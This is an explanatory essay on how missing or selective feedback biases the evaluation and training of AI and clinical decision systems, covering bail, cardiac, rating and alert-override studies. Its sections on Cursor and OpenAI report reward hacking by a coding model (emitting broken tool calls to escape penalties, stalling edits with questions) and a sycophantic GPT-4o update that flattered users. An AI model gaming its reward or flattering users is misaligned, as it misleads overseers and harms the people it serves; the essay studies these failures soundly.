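In the United States, a judge decides at a bail hearing whether a defendant is released or jailed until trial. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so the records contain no such outcome for those the judge detained. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. If the algorithm would release someone the judge detained, there is no record of whether that person would have appeared in court.

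Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, all of whom have a known outcome. The algorithm picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares the failure-to-appear rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants.

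Selection also changes what a model learns. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is for people with given characteristics whom a human chose to let through, rather than for everyone with those characteristics. In some groups, no one is let through. New Hampshire, for example, may refuse bail to people arrested for murder, and reweighting the data on released defendants cannot make up for a group in which no one was released.

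The distortion isn't always large. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome is known only if a worker decided to investigate. A model trained on the investigated calls gave low risk scores to the calls that workers had confidently dismissed, so the model and the workers mostly agreed. In a version with partly artificial labels, a model trained the same way did badly on the dismissed calls, and tests on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem.

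D'Amour describes a similar gap from work for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer granted, but there was no record when the AI would have granted a loan that the officer refused. If the cases without records make up 5% of applications, and wrongly granting a loan counts the same as wrongly refusing one, those cases could raise or lower the AI's overall accuracy relative to the officers' by up to five percentage points.

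The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that a company may assess this incorrectly if it computes accuracy only from observed outcomes.

Medical treatment can hide outcomes even more completely. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, withdrawal of life support or another event such as organ failure made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Developers have sometimes labelled all such patients as non-recoveries, and models trained on those labels largely learn when doctors tend to stop treatment. Treating an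 AI output as correct because no one recorded a correction also replaces an unknown outcome with a convenient one, but it assumes success instead of failure.

Using an AI system can also keep people from seeing the outcomes they need to measure its accuracy. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated the use of models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can avoid needless tests. If a doctor skips a test because the model predicts a normal result, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

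When corrections go unrecorded, the missing information often still exists, unlike in these cases or that of Wald's lost bombers. The reviewer did write a better letter, whereas the detained defendant never had a chance to appear in court.

Recovering the lost corrections would still not give the true error rate. Of the 1,000 wrong drafts, 150 have a correction in the log and 450 have one only in the company's sent mail. Linking the two would raise the logged error rate from 1.5% to 6%. Nobody noticed the other 400 errors, so the company has no record of them, just as the doctors had no results for patients they did not biopsy. To estimate how many such errors there are, the company needs fresh checks, such as random audits.

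### A measured case from heart patients

Selection can inflate an accuracy figure, and Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, showed that it can also make a model rank patients backwards. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm it by threading a tube into the heart's arteries (cardiac catheterization), but only in patients they already suspect of having it. In the study's emergency department data, 2,437 visits led to catheterization, while 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

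Schubert and colleagues took three existing AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and trained them on the catheterized patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a serious cardiovascular event within 30 days, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

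Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose doctors order catheterization for nearly every patient with an abnormal ECG. They usually send patients with a normal ECG home, and order catheterization only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50 of 1,000 ill (5%) | 200 of 1,000 ill (20%) |
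| Tested patients | 40 of 80 ill (50%) | 180 of 900 ill (20%) |
| Untested patients | 10 of 920 ill (1%) | 20 of 100 ill (20%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is correct for that group, but among everyone else a normal ECG means lower risk. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and there was disease that the ECG could not show. Reweighting the cases by ECG alone did not prevent it.

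The drop from about 0.75 to about 0.4 overstates the effect of selection, or at least combines it with the effect of a change in outcome. Untested patients have no catheterization result, so Schubert and colleagues had to use serious cardiovascular events as their outcome instead, and these can have other causes. A further experiment makes it unlikely that this change explains the whole drop. The team trained one model for each form of the disease on Chinese patients who had all had angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. All four models faced the same change of outcome. The models for three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, but the model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310, which means it tended to rank patients in the wrong order.

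Reviewers of AI drafts are in some ways like these doctors, since they often know things that the AI did not. A reviewer who remembers a customer's history may correct a draft that reads well, but pass similar drafts to strangers without checking them closely. A model trained on such corrections to spot errors could learn the wrong warning signs. No study seems to have measured this for chat assistants.

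### Which way the bias runs

So far the log has mostly made the AI look better than it is, but the bias can run the other way.

| Condition | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| Silence counts as success, and few right corrections reach the log | Too low |
| Corrected outputs drop out of the log | Too low |
| People stop using the AI for tasks it does badly | Too low |
| Only rated outputs count, and satisfied users rate more often | Too low |
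| Only rated outputs count, and dissatisfied users rate more often | Too high |
| Experts check only the outputs that drew complaints | Too high |
| The log holds many corrections of outputs that were right | Too high |

An error rate estimated from ratings depends heavily on which drafts are counted. Suppose that 10% of the 10,000 drafts are wrong, and that 5% of the wrong ones get a thumbs-down and 0.5% of the right ones get a thumbs-up. That makes 50 negative ratings and 45 positive ones. An analyst who counts only the rated drafts gets an error rate of 53%, while one who counts the unrated drafts as successes gets 0.5%.

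Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report such a gap in one deployed system, where user ratings implied that 34% of interactions were satisfactory but their method estimated 83%. If each rating was accurate, dissatisfied users would have to rate about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones to produce that difference. The 83% is weak evidence about the size of the gap because it comes from a statistical model rather than an expert check.

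Morandi and Viswanathan's test on public data is more informative. They took a dataset in which GPT-4's scores stand in for the truth and simulated users who rate selectively. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method came within 4 to 13 points, but only because they told it roughly how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without that information, the other versions of the model missed by 22 to 33 points, since many combinations of quality and willingness to rate could produce the same ratings. They argue that any operator can estimate both facts from the rating data, but that may be optimistic, because the balance of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on how good the answers are as well as on who rates them.

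*Who's in Charge?* suggests that ratings of Claude may over-represent very good interactions as well as very bad ones, so dissatisfied users may not always dominate the feedback.

Counting negative comments can also overstate how many users are unhappy. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments in two product surveys with the scores the same people gave. Many users who rated the product highly still left a negative comment, probably because they hoped someone would fix a particular fault.

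Corrections of right outputs can push the logged error rate above the true one even when outputs with no logged correction count as right. In the drafting example, the log misses 850 of the 1,000 errors, so it would show too high an error rate only if it also contained corrections of more than 850 right drafts, or 9.4% of them. That seems unlikely for letters but less so for coding agents, where users push back in nearly half of turns, sometimes only because they have changed their minds. The threshold also falls as the AI improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 drafts were wrong and the log still captured 15% of the errors, it would miss 85, so corrections of 86 right drafts, fewer than 1% of them, would make the AI look worse than it is.

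## What a model learns when corrections are missing

When a team builds training data from a log, the simplest way to handle outputs that nobody commented on is to treat them as approved. In the example of 10,000 drafts, 1,000 are wrong and the log holds corrections to 150 of them, so the other 850 enter the training data as good examples. If we ignore corrections to drafts that were already right, 8.6% of the 9,850 drafts treated as good are wrong, only slightly below the original 10%. If the log held all 600 valid corrections, the figure would be 4.3%.

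A model trained to imitate these drafts will probably make mistakes about as often as the old one. A reward model trained on the same labels may do better. The labels mark all right drafts as approved, but only 85% of wrong ones, so a reward model that can distinguish the two will still score right drafts higher. The gap in approval rates is only 15 percentage points, compared with 60 in a complete log, but the model can still learn from it given enough data.

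More data won't remove the bias if the share of errors recorded differs between kinds of output. Suppose the AI can answer a refund complaint with a short letter or a long one. 10% of the short letters are wrong, and because workers fix them inside the assistant, the log captures 40% of the errors. 20% of the long letters are wrong, but workers usually rework those in the mail program, so the log captures only 10% of the errors. The logged error rates are therefore 4% for short letters and 2% for long ones. A reward model trained on this log will score long letters higher, and a chat model trained to maximise its scores will write more of them. If the model starts with an equal mix and switches entirely to long letters, the true error rate rises from 15% to 20% while the logged rate falls from 3% to 2%.

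### When silence is good evidence

Sometimes a missing correction means that the output was acceptable. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale robot car to drive around a track while an expert watched. The expert took over when the driving was no longer good enough, steered the car back to safety and then handed back control.

The car chooses among 64 short manoeuvres by estimating a cost for each. After each run, the training method uses the expert's behaviour to adjust those estimates:

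- Manoeuvres well before a takeover count as good enough, so their cost should be below a fixed threshold.
- Manoeuvres in the last 15 steps before a takeover (about three metres) count as bad, so their cost should be above it.
- The expert's own steering should cost less than any alternative in the same position.

This is reasonable because the expert watches every action and steps in as soon as the driving becomes unacceptable, and because the car's system records every takeover. None of these conditions holds in the refund example, where workers skim some drafts, may spot a mistake only when the customer writes back, and make three quarters of their corrections where the assistant can't record them.

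Treating silence as approval mislabels a fraction 1 − *cr* of the wrong outputs as good, where *c* is again the share of errors that people correct and *r* is the share of those corrections that the log records. If an expert corrects 95% of the bad driving and the system stores every takeover, the fraction is 5%, compared with 85% in the refund example.

A model can also learn worse behavior if it ignores the periods when the expert doesn't intervene. Spencer and colleagues compared their method, which uses these periods, with one that learned only from the expert's takeovers. On a sharp right turn, the takeover-only method learned to avoid collisions with fewer samples of expert control (223 against 311), but it drove in a jerky, weaving way because its data consisted largely of emergency recoveries and left out the ordinary driving between takeovers. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared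 with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human driver.

The method still depends on the expert's standards. In simulation, the car learned nothing from an expert who almost never stepped in, even though the recording was complete. And because the expert steps in only when the driving isn't good enough, the absence of a correction can't show which of two acceptable manoeuvres is better.

### Failures that dropped out of training at Cursor

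Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (small units of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model, tests it for serious declines, and releases the new version.

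In a controlled comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results are encouraging, but unnoticed errors and users who gave up without complaining could make both look better than they are.

Cursor's model Composer often makes tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Some calls are invalid, for example because they are formatted wrongly. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training, which may have looked like ordinary data cleaning. Because Composer never received a negative reward for these calls, it learned to emit broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail.

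For example, suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of +1 and a failed one gets −1. If the probability of success is *p*, the average reward is 2*p* − 1, so a task with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6. A broken call carries no penalty because the example never reaches training, so it is the better option whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

A discarded example gives training no information, which is different from a reward of zero. But training makes the failed attempts less likely, so other outputs must become more likely, and broken calls are among the few outputs that training never discourages.

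Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. With the invented rewards, a broken call would then earn −1, so any attempt with some chance of success would be better than a broken call.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

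In the first case, Cursor's own filter removed failed attempts from the data, so the problem is similar to missing human corrections but not the same. In both, some bad outputs aren't penalized when they should be. Composer could also trigger the filter directly by producing a malformed call. A model that drafts letters has less control over where a worker edits them, but it could still drift towards the kinds of letter that people tend to fix where the edits aren't recorded. Nobody seems to have tested whether training causes this drift in practice.

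Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and that each attempt to exploit the reward becomes in effect a bug report. That seems fair for the two cases they describe, because invalid calls and a falling rate of edits both appear in the company's own data. But if a user repairs the code in another editor, the company gets no report.

### Learning from copies and clicks

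A team can also do the opposite and count silence against an output. This tends to happen with implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour, such as copying an answer, rather than from ratings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how to train a reward model when the log records only positive actions such as copying, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies an answer if and only if they like it and are inclined to act.

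| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked the answer** | Copied | Not copied |
| **Disliked the answer** | Not copied | Not copied |

Three of the four groups look the same in the log, so it doesn't show for certain that a user disliked any particular answer. Users also react to some kinds of answers more often than others. For example, people often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a friendly reply in a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad will therefore undervalue casual chat.

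The proposed method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the chance *y* that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates the chance *t* that the user was inclined to act. For an answer that the user did not copy, the chance that the user liked it anyway is:

*y*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *yt*)

Suppose *y* is 0.7 for both a factual answer and a casual reply, while *t* is 0.9 for the factual answer and 0.1 for the casual reply. If the user copies neither, the chance that the user liked the response falls to 19% for the factual answer but only to 68% for the casual reply. The method uses these percentages as training labels instead of labeling both responses "disliked", then updates both networks and recalculates the percentages.

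The same formula works when a missing correction is treated as approval. In this case, *y* is the chance that a draft is wrong, and *t* is the chance that a correction to a wrong draft reaches the log. With *y* at 10% and *t* at 15%, a draft without a logged correction has an 8.6% chance of being wrong, which matches the 850 wrong drafts among 9,850.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets already labeled for helpfulness, quality or safety. They simulated which users would respond, then compared the trained reward models' predictions with the true labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

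| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. But both parts of the correction matter. On the safety dataset, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the method could no longer allow for a user liking an answer they didn't copy, and to 0.65 when it could no longer learn how the chance of a response varies.

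ImplicitRM helped most when responses were rare. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users responded and about 0.10 when 90% did. Real products are probably closer to the 10% case, because few people rate answers.

The team also used the reward models to train chat models, and had another language model judge how safe the chat models were. On the HarmBench safety test, a Qwen2.5 model scored 0.84 after training with the naive reward model and 0.93 after training with ImplicitRM. The choice of reward model therefore affected the chat model's behaviour, at least in safety training on simulated feedback.

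It is less clear how well this would work on a real log. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct. But under their assumptions, the chance of a copy is *y* × *t*. If 70% of people like an answer and 10% of those people copy it, 7% of people copy it. The result is the same if 10% like it and 70% of those people copy it. The log alone can't separate these two cases, so the method has to rely on patterns across answers and on the design of its networks. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same difficulty with ratings, and their estimates were much worse without outside information about who responds.

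The method also assumes that people copy only answers they like. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be noisy, for example when someone clicks by accident. The refund letter is a harder case because the worker copied the draft to correct it. ImplicitRM would treat that copy as certain approval, so if the correction went unrecorded, the uncorrected draft would become a positive example.

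### Thumbs-up ratings at Meta

Meta ran into several of these problems while training chat models to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of these models. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies, and smaller models learned to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation or press thumbs-up.

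In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation agreed well with the main reward model about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the thumbs models favoured wordy answers over questions.
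- Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common.
- The balance of positive and negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the label from the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

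The paper doesn't measure these biases, so their size is unknown. In the first, Meta's thumbs models undervalued questions because questions earned no thumbs-up, whereas Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many because asking carried no penalty. In both cases users had said little about whether the questions were useful, and the training system assigned them a value anyway.

Meta's twelfth version also made the team more cautious. A reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained the model too hard against an imperfect reward. This failure involved the reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, so it is not direct evidence about thumbs-up ratings.

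Afterwards, the team aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. It used the predictions of user behaviour only as extra scores for choosing among several candidate replies, and trained on the best ones. Meta was also trying to increase engagement, and an engaging reply may well be wrong, so success by Meta's measures would not show that the models had become more accurate.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

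In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

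Before its release, the update did well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

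One weakness of the trial is that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If users reward agreeable answers, a model trained to be agreeable will do well in such a trial.

Judging by the published account, this was mainly a problem of biased ratings. Users pressed thumbs-up and OpenAI stored the ratings, but approval was a poor guide to whether an answer was good for the user. More ratings of the same kind would only have measured that approval more precisely. Missing corrections may have added to the problem, since someone who follows flattering advice and regrets it a month later is unlikely to go back and rate the answer. OpenAI offers no evidence either way.

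At Meta, some feedback was missing and some was misleading. When a useful question gets no thumbs-up, a team might recover the missing signal by linking the question to the better answer that followed. If a flattering goodbye gets a thumbs-up, the team should not take it at face value.

### Retraining on the model's own log

Once a company has trained a new model on its log, that model produces the next log. Suppose the company with the refund letters retrains every few months on drafts that have no recorded correction, and each new model reproduces the mix of right and wrong drafts in its training data. Let *w* again be the share of right drafts that people overrule, and *s* the share of those corrections that the log records. The odds of an error, meaning wrong drafts divided by right ones, then change in each round as follows:

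new odds = old odds × (1 − *cr*)/(1 − *ws*)

If the log captures 15% of the errors and no corrections of correct drafts, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.6% after one round and to 2.1% after ten. With complete recording, it would be below 2.1% after two rounds. So the loop can improve a model even when most corrections are missing, but much more slowly.

The model gets worse if people's recorded corrections fall mostly on good drafts. This could happen if workers polish good drafts inside the assistant and rewrite hopeless ones elsewhere. If the log captures corrections to 10% of the right drafts and 5% of the wrong ones, the model's error rate rises from 10% to 16% after ten rounds.

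Perhaps a more likely problem is that the log captures some kinds of error but never others. If 500 of the 1,000 wrong drafts have errors that the log captures 30% of the time, and the other 500 have errors that it never captures, the log still starts with 150 corrections. After ten rounds, the first kind has almost disappeared, and the true error rate has fallen to 5.4%. But the logged error rate has fallen from 1.5% to less than 0.05%, so the company has little reason to look for the remaining errors.

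Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on selected data can go wrong much faster. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data that later models learn from, as when borrowers adjust their finances to meet a lender's criteria. An earlier theorem, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down when the company sees every outcome:

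*εβ*/*γ* < 1

Here *ε* limits how far the data shift when the model changes, *β* limits how much such a shift alters the direction training pushes the model, and *γ* measures how sharply the training loss curves. If the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to a stable model, one that fits the data its own use produces.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the company sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. Their counterexample can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Of these applicants, 90% are type A and 10% are type B. The lender's model has only one adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for type B and lowers it by the same amount for type A. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

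With every outcome available, the best setting is zero, which gives everyone a 50% predicted chance of repayment, and the lender accepts them all. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only type B. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum in a single round. If the maximum is 3, the predicted chance for type A is about 5%, although all of them would have repaid. The lender never makes another type A loan, so later data can't correct the mistake.

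The applicants in this example don't react to the model, so *ε* is zero and the theorem's condition holds easily. Selection alone causes the failure. The model is unrealistically crude, and the proof shows only that retraining on accepted cases carries no general guarantee, not how often real systems fail.

Valdrighi and colleagues replace each missing outcome with a range. For example, if the chance that a rejected applicant would repay is between 10% and 30%, the lender trains against an upper bound on the loss over that range. They prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable model, but not that it converges. If one round of their method is never more than *κ* away from a round with full information, and *η* = *εβ*/*γ*, the eventual distance is at most *κ*/(1 − *η*). This limit is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people and knows more about those it rejects.

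They tested the method in a simulated lending market, with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds. It came closer to the stable model than any alternative they tried. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted applicants alone, presumably because the earlier rounds had also left out similar people.

A company that treats silence as approval would have to remove the labels it assigned to unknown outcomes before it could apply this remedy to AI outputs.

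Errors can also pass from one model to the next through the prompts used in training. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them. Replies still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of earlier turns in its training prompts, which were logged conversations. An uncorrected factual error in those turns might spread in a similar way, though the experiment tested only emojis.

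### Simulations of clinical model updating

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome that later serves as its label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give comfort care instead of treatment. If the patient then dies, the records show the prediction as correct.

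The team simulated this with data from 31,269 intensive-care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the team changed the patient's label from survived to died. They then updated the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

When clinicians always followed the model, the false positive rate (the share of surviving patients who the model predicted would die) started at 20% and rose with each update. In one of the experiments, AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed steady throughout, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives.

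Without the feedback, a model that the team updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years of data, but with the feedback, the unchanged model did better. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of data, and more slowly when the team retrained on all the data, including data from before the model was in use.

The rise also slowed in runs where clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate increased, but this happened for one type of model and not another. The team measured the rate on the original data, where the second model's false positives became rarer, so clinicians grew more confident in that model while it was getting worse on new patients.

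The most effective remedy, dropping every new case in which the model had predicted death, worked nearly as well as removing exactly the cases with false labels. Discarding cases had caused the problem at Cursor, where the model could avoid a penalty by getting its output discarded. The clinical model was not trained with a reward, and the original data still contained plenty of deaths to learn from.

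Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. The clinicians in their simulation never corrected the false predictions that caused the damage, so the study isn't strictly about unrecorded corrections. The closest equivalent in the refund example is the 400 drafts whose errors nobody noticed. If the company later judges new drafts against its sent letters, it will treat those errors as correct.

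Successful interventions can lead a new model to underestimate risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks no longer match real ones. Suppose a score flags certain patients as high-risk, doctors treat them early, and most recover. A new score trained on those recoveries may rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors who rely on it may stop giving the treatment that kept such patients well.

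### When the loop stays stable

Some of these loops are harmless or even useful. In the refund example, the model improves as long as a larger share of wrong drafts than of right ones are left out of the log. It approaches zero errors only if every kind of error has some chance of being caught and recorded. The robot car comes close to meeting both conditions.

Where people miss errors or fix them elsewhere, the company needs some labels that don't depend on the model's decisions or on users' willingness to respond. The original records partly served this purpose in the intensive-care simulation, but they only slowed the damage. Valdrighi and colleagues need similar labels for their remedy, because setting the range for a rejected applicant requires knowing how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar people. Data on accepted applicants can't establish this, so in one experiment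 they estimated that rate by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

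## What override records from clinical alerts leave out

Hospitals were recording how people overrule software long before chat assistants existed. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the system checks the order against the patient's record and may show a warning. If the doctor goes ahead anyway, the system records an override. Most of these systems apply fixed rules that experts wrote, and most of the main studies predate 2025, so the results don't measure how good current AI is. But override records are the longest record of people overruling software, and researchers can compare them with patients' charts to find what they leave out.

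### From an order to a stored override

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied such a system in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Suppose a doctor there prescribes sildenafil to a patient who already takes tamsulosin, a combination that can make blood pressure fall sharply. The system checks the order and the patient's current medicines against about 5,000 drug interaction rules and finds a match.

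If the interaction is life-threatening, the doctor has to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it is fairly minor, a note appears without interrupting the doctor. This pair falls in between, so the doctor must either cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor picks a reason from a menu: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other", with a box for free text.

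The system then stores the two drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the reason. Anything the doctor does later, such as checking the patient's blood pressure, goes into the chart and not into this entry.

### Override rates and who was right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies. Across these studies, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The ranges are also wide within each type of alert.

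| Alert concerns | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Each research team wrote criteria for judging overrides of a given type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. A pharmacist, doctor or nurse then read the chart to see whether the prescriber's reason met the criteria and whether the facts supported it. For example, if a doctor had overridden a dose warning because the patient had tolerated the dose before, the reviewer looked for earlier prescriptions.

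Reviewers within a team usually agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that measured it. This shows that they applied the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria were right. Differences in criteria probably explain part of the spread from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. Charts also leave out some of what the doctor knew, such as a remark the patient made during the visit.

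Slight and colleagues' panel judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, mainly on the basis of the drugs involved. If a combination carried a known risk, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure, the panel counted the override as inappropriate. It could therefore have misclassified an override that a doctor made for a good reason specific to one patient. The sample also came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may be too high for prescribers in general.

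You can't tell from the override rate alone whether the doctors or the software were right. A rate of 90% could come from careful doctors whose software is usually wrong, or from tired doctors who dismiss nearly everything. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found some of both in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts about 20 medications and judged whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were appropriate.

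| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant to the patient** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert not relevant** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Of the 355 overrides, 340 (96%) were justified. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, more than half. Habit may be part of the reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm. The Seoul figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about the doctors' responses (kappa 0.28) and the 20 alerts were ones that doctors overrode especially often.

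Override rates also depend on who receives the alert and which patient it concerns. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 4% for other patients. They may well have reasoned that a drug the patient had already taken without harm was safe to prescribe again. A hospital that compared departments by override rate alone could easily mistake this difference between patients for a difference in care.

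### Reasons that explain little

The reasons doctors select from the menu could help reviewers check overrides, but they are often uninformative. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues examined two and a half years of records from two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts. For 37.7% of the overrides, the menu choice was that no reason had been selected. For another 43.4%, it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert.

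The system asked for a reason every time doctors overrode an alert, but they typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Duplicate-drug warnings made up about 80% of all alerts, and a doctor could trigger several of them by combining tablets of different strengths for one dose of warfarin.

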